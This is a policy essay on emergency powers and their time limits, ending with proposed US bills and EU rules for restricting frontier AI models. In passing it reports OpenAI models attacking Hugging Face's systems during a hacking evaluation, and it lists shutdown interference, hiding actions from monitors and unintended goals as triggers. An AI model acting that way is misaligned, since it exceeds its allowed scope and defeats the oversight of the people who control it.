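A US president who declares a national emergency can use special powers, such as freezing foreign property. In the early 1970s, senators discovered that four old emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. The Congressional Research Service describes how Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

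Far more than four national emergencies are in effect today. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026, 47 of which presidents had made or renewed within the previous year. Counts differ slightly because the status of a few others is unclear. On February 1, 2019, only 30 were in effect, according to FAS (2019).

The oldest emergency dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). In November 2026 the president continued it for a 48th year. The reasons given in the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) are that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January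 1981. The president had so little need to persuade anyone that the notice does not mention that year's conflict in Iran, which would have been an obvious and stronger reason.

In another example, from *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026), President Trump declared an energy emergency in January 2025, citing insufficient production. He renewed it a year later without further explanation, even though his administration was trying to block wind power.

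The original Act relied on Congress as the main check, letting the two chambers end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that this kind of legislative veto was unconstitutional. Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has ended only one emergency by joint resolution, the one for COVID-19, in April 2023.

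In February 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Fortune (2026) reported. Overriding a veto would have required 287 votes with the same 430 members voting. The Act also requires each chamber to consider a vote every six months, but National Taxpayers Union's *Congress Should End the US-Canada Trade Emergency* (2026) says that the House repeatedly changed its rules in 2025 to avoid this. A letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine lists four such changes, each of which redefined "calendar day" so that the deadline for a vote would not arrive. The Supreme Court struck down the tariffs later that month because the emergency statute did not authorise them, but courts seldom examine whether an emergency exists at all.

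Presidents have ended about 30 emergencies themselves, but emergencies have rarely ended because they reached their expiry date. One of the emergencies about Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because its renewal notice was late. An emergency that protected Russian property tied to a uranium deal expired in 2013, a year after President Obama had declared a new one with the same practical effect.

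Presidents have also used emergencies to extend powers that would otherwise have expired. The Brennan Center's list contains six emergencies titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", the first from 1983. Congress had let its export control statute lapse, so presidents kept the rules in force under emergency powers. The sixth emergency began in August 2001 and was still in force in 2026. The export control statute that Congress passed in 2018, which the Commerce Department later used against Fable 5, has no expiry date.

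### The Patriot Act's temporary powers

Congress passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001. It set 16 of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The two that stayed temporary let investigators monitor a suspect who kept changing phones and obtain business records with a secret court order. Congress grouped these two with a third temporary power, created in 2004, to monitor foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

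Congress extended these three powers several times, sometimes for only a few months. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using the business records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The powers lapsed on June 1, 2015, when the Senate could not agree on a bill. Congress restored them the next day but ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020, after the two chambers failed to agree on further reforms, and Congress had still not revived them years later. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun before they lapsed.

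The deadlines had little effect while most legislators and voters did not know how the government was using the powers. After the leak, the next deadline gave critics a vote that supporters could not avoid. Without that deadline, critics would have needed a majority to repeal an existing power, which is much harder than refusing to renew one. But an expiry date cannot reveal misuse, and reform in this case also depended on a man who broke the law to disclose it.

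### Six years without public money

In Germany, a court decides whether to renew an antidemocratic party's exclusion from public funding. After the constitutional court refused to ban the National Democratic Party in 2017, parliament amended the constitution so that the court could cut off such a party's funding instead. In January 2024, the court excluded the National Democratic Party, by then renamed Die Heimat, from state funding and related tax benefits for six years.

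The exclusion ends in January 2030 unless the government or a chamber of parliament applies for another six years. The applicant would have to show again that the party aims to undermine or abolish the democratic order. This is much better than a president's notice, because those who want the restriction don't decide whether it continues.

The exclusion can outlast its term, though. If the applicants seek renewal at least six months before it expires, it stays in force until the court rules. The court took about four and a half years to decide the original application. If a renewal took as long, the party could go without funding for about four extra years even if it then won. The law also sets no limit on the number of renewal applications. Nobody can yet judge how well the time limit works, because the first term has not ended.

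### What made the difference

| Restriction | Who decides on renewal | What they must find | Limit on renewals | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIMI ban | Government, then a judge it picks | Sufficient cause | None | Nine bans, one short gap |
| US emergencies | The president | Nothing specific | None | 47 made or renewed in a year |
| Patriot Act powers | Congress | Nothing specific | None | 14 of 16 permanent, 2 lapsed |
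| Die Heimat's funding | Constitutional court | The party still meets the legal test | None | First term ends in 2030 |

Who decides on renewal seems to matter most. Presidents renew their own emergencies almost automatically, while Congress twice failed to renew surveillance powers that the government wanted. A duty to find new facts is less useful if the officials who decide on renewal also choose the facts, as the long list of grounds against SIMI suggests. Four cases are too few to prove this, and they differ in many other ways.

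A fixed time limit is the surest way to end a restriction, but it applies whether or not the danger has passed. Britain set one for the measures that replaced its control orders on terrorism suspects. They could last two years at most, and the home secretary could then impose new ones only if the suspect had been involved in terrorism again since the first set began. Most of the first group of restrictions ended in early 2014 as a result, which left the government with less control over people it still thought dangerous. In 2021 Parliament raised the limit to five years.

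Reformers in the United States want emergencies to end by default. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a proposal to end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approves it. A president would then need a majority in Congress to continue an emergency, whereas opponents now need two-thirds to end one against the president's wishes. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would set the limit at 20 days on which the chambers are in session, which can take much longer than 20 calendar days.

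### How long is 90 days for an AI model?

A month or two is very short for a party ban or a national emergency, but not for an order against a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 153 days later. A two-month order taking Fable 5 offline on its release day would have covered about 40% of the time before Fable 5.2 came out.

| Length of order | Share of the 153 days |
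| --- | --- |
| 18 days, as in the actual case | 12% |
| 45 days | 29% |
| 90 days | 59% |
| 45 days, then another 90 | 88% |
| One year | 239% |

If officials had renewed an order once, for a total of 135 days, the model would have been on sale for 18 days before its successor arrived. An order with a one-year term, like that of US emergencies, would still have been in force when the successor arrived.

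A developer also keeps its lead for less than the 153 days, because competitors release models in the meantime. The administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, 29 days after Fable 5 came out. Even a 45-day order would have given OpenAI more than two weeks in which Anthropic's newest model was unavailable. This is one interval between releases and others may differ, and some customers would wait. But an official who wanted to help a competitor could do so without renewing an order.

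An order with a short time limit may end before the developer has fixed a real flaw. Anthropic trained a filter against one reported technique in less than 18 days, but a model that can help people make biological weapons might need months of retraining, and testers would then need time to check the result. If the order ended automatically on day 45, the public would get the dangerous model back. A reckless developer could therefore wait for the deadline without fixing anything.

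The expiry date should therefore force a new decision without guaranteeing that the restriction ends. The first order could last only as long as a proper test takes, probably a few weeks. To extend it, officials would have to show an independent body that the current version of the model still fails that test. A developer that fixed the flaw early could ask for the same test at once. A cap on renewals makes sense for moderate dangers such as minor software flaws, but not for a model that might help cause mass deaths.

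Officials could still evade these rules by letting an order expire and issuing another on the same evidence, perhaps against the developer's next model. The law should treat the new order as a renewal, subject to the same test and outside approval.

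## Which laws and bills would limit misuse, and where are their gaps?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Congress has not passed, has the most complete safeguards of the three texts. It would require stated reasons, a hearing, court involvement and an expiry date for orders. But courts normally couldn't review an order during its first 45 days, and officials could avoid all of these safeguards by naming a different danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let a developer go to court immediately, but its orders would never expire. The EU AI Act, which is already law, lets the European Commission take a model off the market on looser grounds than either bill would allow.

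Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

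Lieu wants his bill passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill if it hasn't passed by then, though Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls. The Senate may produce its own version. Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a similar power, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

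The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The EU's amendments to the Act mainly delayed rules for high-risk uses of AI and left the basic procedure for these models in place.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act, Articles 90 to 94 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A "covered incident" has occurred | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
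| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | European Commission |
| Reasons | Preliminary basis at first, full written finding for a final order | None owed to the company; a report to Congress | Exact grounds |
| Publication | Final orders, renewals and rescissions | No duty to publish, but the company must tell users | No duty in these articles |
| Hearing | Decision within 30 days of an application | Request for reconsideration, decided within 5 days | At least 10 working days to respond beforehand, unless urgent |
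| Court | After a final order, except for some constitutional claims | At once, and no later than 60 days after the order | At once, and within about two months |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90, renewable without limit | None | None |

### How close must the catastrophe be?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

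- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This is far narrower than "national security", and an official could hardly use it against a developer for refusing a contract term or criticising the president. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the catastrophe is years away. The word "material" sets no minimum probability. The bill's test is closer to the German potentiality test for party bans than to Strasbourg's imminent danger test.

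The few minor software flaws that Anthropic said the Fable 5 bypass had uncovered would almost certainly not meet this definition. The government's wider fear, that someone would unlock all of the model's hacking skills, might have met it. It is unclear how much Anthropic's main defence, that eight other models could do the same thing, would have helped. The bill excludes information only if it is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, and the models behind all the leading chatbots are foundation models. Anthropic could still have argued that help anyone can get from a competitor's model is "publicly available". Congress should settle this point because the same-facts test depends on it.

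The bill also gives the secretary little incentive to gather good evidence. Before making a final finding, he must test the model using any methods he has published. If he has published none, he can make the finding without a technical assessment, so a secretary who wants more discretion has a reason not to publish any.

### June 12 under the two bills

The table shows what would have happened if each bill had been law on June 12, 2026, and the government had used it against Fable 5 that day. For the FRONTIER Act, it shows the outcome if Anthropic and the secretary had both used all the time the bill allows.

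| Date | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 12 | Provisional order takes effect | Order takes effect, and Anthropic can go to court |
| June 14 | | Last day to ask for reconsideration |
| June 15 | Last day to send Congress the order | |
| June 19 | | Answer due, and silence counts as a refusal |
| June 22 | Last day to apply for a hearing | |
| July 22 | Decision due after the hearing | |
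| July 27 | Order lapses, unless a final order replaces it | |
| August 11 | | Last day to go to court |
| October 25 | Final order lapses, unless the secretary renews it | Order still in force |

The real order ended on June 30, after 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court can review a provisional order only after a final order has followed. All 18 days would have fallen within the provisional order, so they could have passed without court review. The secretary could also withdraw a provisional order on day 44 and never have to defend it in court.

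The bill would still have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. Before issuing an order, the secretary would have had to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger left no time for that. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that officials reportedly gave Anthropic might have been enough. But the order would have had to describe the dangerous behaviour, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any correction that would remove the risk. A source close to Anthropic said the company had received almost none of this information in June.

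Once it had trained its new filter, Anthropic could have applied to have the order lifted and received an answer within 14 days. The secretary must lift an order when its stated conditions are met. He also can't issue a second provisional order for substantially the same conduct unless the facts are materially different, which blocks the simplest way around an expiry date.

A developer can shorten the wait by requesting a hearing early. If Anthropic had asked for one on June 12, the decision would have been due by July 12, and the provisional order would have lapsed a week later unless a final order replaced it. A secretary who missed the decision deadline could not issue a final order until he had decided, and the provisional order would still lapse on day 45. Delay would therefore end the government's restriction, whereas in most of the older cases it hurt the target.

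At the hearing, the secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information he relied on. The section has no exception for classified evidence, although a government would probably claim one anyway. The main weakness is that the review is not independent, because the secretary who issued the order also rules on the challenge and can appoint the officer who conducts the hearing.

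Under the bill, a company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This is a large improvement on export law, because export controls are exempt from that kind of review. Under American administrative law, an agency acts arbitrarily if it treats similar cases differently without a good explanation. Anthropic could therefore have shown a judge its tests of the eight other models and made the government respond to them.

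The FRONTIER Act would require the court to set a timetable within 10 days, but it would make it unusually difficult to get an order suspended while the case is heard. Judges normally suspend a government order if the challenger is likely to win and the other circumstances favour suspension. Under the bill, the court could suspend a final order only if it "determines" that the order is unlawful. A judge can rarely be that sure in the first week of a case, so most developers would have to wait for something close to a full ruling.

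The secretary alone decides whether to renew a restriction, but must make a new written finding based on current facts, which the developer can challenge in court. This is better than the rule for American national emergencies, but the official who wanted the restriction still makes the first decision on renewing it.

Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model it names and any later model trained in substantial part on that model's outputs or weights. Without this rule, a developer could change a dangerous model slightly and release it under another name. But if the secretary had renewed the Fable 5 order in October, it would have run until January 23, 2027. It might then have covered Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, depending on how Anthropic had trained it.

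### Could a retaliation claim go to court early?

The FRONTIER Act bans early court review except for claims that "this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore go to court at once to argue that Congress had no right to create the power, or that the structure of the secretary's office is unconstitutional.

On the most natural reading, the exception doesn't cover retaliation claims or complaints that the secretary unfairly refused to hear a company before acting. A company claiming retaliation accepts that the power may be valid, but objects that officials used it in its case to punish it for criticising them. The exception's wording resembles a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), when it let companies take objections to an agency's basic structure to a district court before the agency's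 own proceedings had ended.

A developer could reply that "authority" includes the authority to issue this particular order. It could also cite *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar constitutional claims from the courts. But the FRONTIER Act is quite clear, and the government would say that it only postpones such claims until the final order. That answer fails if the secretary withdraws the provisional order and never issues a final one. A judge might then let the claim go ahead, but a developer could not count on it.

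The delay matters because early relief protected Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Judge Lin suspended the designation and the boycott 17 days after Anthropic sued. Under the FRONTIER Act's rules, she probably could not have done so for up to 45 days.

Congress could close the gap by adding claims that a particular order violates the Constitution. Nearly every developer would then allege retaliation to reach a judge sooner. To limit this, the bill could require the developer to show first that the secretary had not restricted a comparable model. A model that might help someone start a pandemic could stay offline while the judge considered the claim.

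### What the AI Kill Switch Act would miss

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep a working ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to use it. According to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June, and Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process. His office said the bill addresses both the Fable 5 shutdown and the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face.

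As written, it may cover neither. The secretary can act only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred, for example:

- The system interferes with an instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability or action from a monitoring system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

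All of these must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found the bypass, and Anthropic knew of no harm from a bypass. Anthropic would therefore have had a strong argument that no covered incident had occurred. The Commerce Department could still have sent its export letter, because the bill removes no existing powers.

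The Hugging Face attack also began in a test. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI told reporters that it happened during an internal evaluation designed to prompt models to attempt advanced hacking. The government could argue that the test ended when the models reached another company's computers, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was one structured test. The exclusion is sensible for tests that stay contained, because developers would otherwise stop looking for dangerous behaviour. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it once a system affects anyone outside the test.

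The revenue threshold creates another gap. The bill covers a company only if it offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, so it had no revenue. Fable 5 was three days old on June 12 and had earned nothing in 2025. A court might read "such technology" as a whole family of models, but a literal reading would exempt every new model, and new models are the most likely to have unknown dangers.

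The homeland security secretary could fix this by rule, because the bill requires him to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. He must consider factors such as national security and the burden on small businesses, but he would still have broad discretion. The same official would therefore issue the orders and define which companies can receive them.

Requiring an actual incident protects rivals well, because officials can't restrict a developer on a prediction. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, there may be no incident until people start dying, and officials couldn't use the emergency power before then. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe, but the emergency power in the text doesn't allow that.

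The bill would let a developer petition the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as it received an order, but sets no deadline or standard of review for the court. The same court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's designation. At that speed, a petition filed on June 12 would have been decided on December 29. The court could suspend the order in the meantime, though it refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation.

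The 60-day limit on going to court makes the lack of an expiry date worse. An order that was justified in June might be unnecessary by the following spring, when it would be too late for the developer to petition. The bill also has no procedure for asking the secretary to lift such an order, so an official could keep it in place for as long as they found the company a nuisance.

The bill would also require developers to be able to suspend any account that the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the terms of service, and he could include such suspensions in an emergency order. The order would require a covered incident and have to be proportionate to it. But after a real incident, he could add the accounts of an opposition party's campaign to a list of risky users. The developer could appeal, but it might not want to spend money defending one customer, and the bill gives the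 customer no right to appeal.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act relies on tests and negotiation. The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert it that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. This process suits the same-facts test because the same evaluators can examine a competitor's model.

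Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text requires serious concern only for the request to reduce a risk. A request for withdrawal, the most severe measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would probably demand strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, but a developer can't tell from the Act how much evidence that is.

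The Commission's "request" is effectively an order, because a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. Fines under the FRONTIER Act, at most $10 million a day, would take 30 days to reach that amount.

Article 94 takes its safeguards from the EU's general rules on unsafe products. The Commission must state its exact grounds and tell the developer how to challenge the measure. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before acting. If the Commission had started this procedure against Fable 5 on June 12, it could not have acted before June 26. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

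The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure, and ask the court's president to suspend it in the meantime. Misuse of power is one of the grounds for annulment, so the developer could bring a retaliation claim immediately, although it would still need evidence of motive. On this point the European law protects rivals better than the FRONTIER Act does.

The Act's biggest weakness is that a withdrawal has no expiry date. The Commission also isn't neutral, because although it sells no AI models, it wants European developers to grow. Most of the companies it can restrict are American or Chinese, so even an honest withdrawal could look protectionist. Publishing the test results for comparable European models would best address that suspicion, but these articles don't require it.

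### Could an official simply name another danger?

The FRONTIER Act's most ambitious clause makes its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law can authorise such a limit unless it expressly refers to this section. A developer could ignore an order that broke this rule, and could sue to have it declared invalid. The clause covers anything that has the effect of limiting development, so it would also stop a compute cutoff imposed because of such a risk.

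But the clause applies only if the action is based in substantial part on imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still cite emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence instead, as it did in June. The clause also would not clearly cover the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic or the Federal Trade Commission's investigation.

The bill therefore gives officials a reason to describe a danger as less than catastrophic. An official who claims that a model could kill thousands of people would need a written finding and would face a hearing, court review and an expiry date. If the official claims only that the model might help a foreign army, a private letter would be enough, with no expiry date and almost no court review.

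A court could examine the actual ground on which officials acted, not just the one they wrote down, because the clause refers to the former. David Sacks's remark in June about a "cyber weapon" would have been useful evidence. But the developer would then have to argue in public that the government considered its model catastrophically dangerous, which few companies would want to explain to their customers.

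The clause also does little about informal pressure. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. The clause would make such a request unenforceable if officials based it on catastrophic risk, but a company could still choose to comply.

Congress could extend the clause to any federal action that takes a released model away from the general public, whatever the stated reason. This would have covered the June letter, which in practice forced a worldwide shutdown. It would not cover ordinary export controls on sales to China or the Pentagon's choice of its own suppliers. The clause would still be hard to word, because an export rule, like the June letter, can be narrow on paper and still force a general shutdown.

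Because the FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce secretary exclusive authority to act on catastrophic risk, no other department could step in on those grounds if the secretary was slow or was protecting a friendly developer, even if the danger was real. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both as written, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown because of a past incident but perhaps not because of an imminent catastrophe, and judges would have to resolve the question during an emergency.

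### The licensed auditors

The FRONTIER Act would create a new kind of private auditor, the independent verification organisation. A developer would have to retain one if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The auditor would see the developer's unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether its precautions were good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement.

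If an auditor finds that a model falls short of this standard and poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor must refer the matter to the Commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must then consider an emergency order, but doesn't have to issue one and can issue one without a referral. Auditors would therefore warn the government early, but they could not block a bad order.

The Commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would license the auditors. The bill does not require Senate confirmation, a fixed term or any particular expertise for the post. The secretary must consult the under secretary before finding a model dangerous, but does not need the under secretary's agreement. The same department would write the rules for auditors, choose who may audit, receive their warnings, issue the orders and hear the first challenge.

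The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor's plan was misleading, if the auditor failed to follow it or lost its independence from the industry, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. The auditor would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

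These rules could become a second route to capture, because an official who controls the auditors can influence the evidence for an order without signing the order himself. He could easily allege that an auditor's methods are "obsolete", because the field changes every few months. An auditor that kept clearing a disfavoured developer could lose its licence on that ground, which would warn other auditors against doing the same. The developer would then have to find a new auditor or face fines of up to $1 million a day. If the official had licensed only two or three firms, the new auditor might be one he trusted to find against the developer.

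An honest auditor would also risk more by missing a danger than by raising a false alarm. The bill takes away an auditor's licence for wrongly clearing a model, but names no penalty for a mistaken alarm made in good faith. It also protects auditors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A bias towards caution may be right for a technology that could kill many people, but a secretary who wants to restrict a rival could wait for a nervous auditor's referral and present the order as an independent expert's advice.

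Developers might capture the auditors too, since each developer would choose its own auditor from the licensed firms and presumably pay it. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether the auditors were independent. Because the Commerce Department doesn't control that office, its reports might also expose political pressure. But the reports would cover the whole market and come too late for a developer that is already offline.

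Two changes could make the auditors a real protection for rivals. First, Congress could let a body outside the department decide whether an auditor keeps its licence. In the bill, expert panels only advise. Second, Congress could require any auditor that refers a model to check whether competing models have the same fault. These comparisons would be fairly easy if several developers shared an auditor, but they would need strict rules to protect trade secrets.

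### Sponsors, critics and a vote in Congress

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors present it as a way to protect the public from catastrophe and give developers clear rules. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill focuses on only a handful of companies. That spares small firms most of the cost, but it also means auditors can give early warning only about the biggest developers. An emergency order can still apply to any developer whose model passes the computing threshold. If a smaller company trained a dangerous model, the government would depend mainly on the company's own incident reports.

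State lawmakers have objected most strongly to the bill's limits on state laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of those limits. As introduced, the bill would override much of these laws, which are hard to use against a rival, and would add a power that is easier to misuse.

The sponsors may have accepted part of this criticism. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that an outline Trahan published on November 19 would let states keep laws that are more protective. No revised bill text had followed by late November.

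The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident and a proportionate response, so Charles (2026) is unfair to describe it, in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, as letting the government shut down AI "on a whim". The better criticism is that nobody outside the department has to agree that the incident occurred before the order takes effect, and nothing makes the department reconsider it later. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, but this is little evidence of which officials voters would trust to use it.

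Neither bill lets Congress end an order without passing a new law. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to send each order to four committees within three days, while the AI Kill Switch Act requires a report but sets no deadline. The Supreme Court has ruled out a legislative veto, but Congress could copy the reform proposed for national emergencies, under which an order would end after a few weeks unless both chambers approved it.

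That would be a risky safeguard for a single company's model. A majority could vote to keep a critic's model offline and to release a donor's, and a deadlocked Congress would release a dangerous model by doing nothing. Legislators are better placed to judge the power as a whole, after several orders, than to judge the technical evidence for one. A sunset clause would make them review the whole power. Senator Hawley's AI testing bill has one, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power and the AI Kill Switch Act do not. If Congress added one to the FRONTIER Act, it could consult the published final orders when it voted. It would also need to require publication of the provisional orders, since a court may never have reviewed them.
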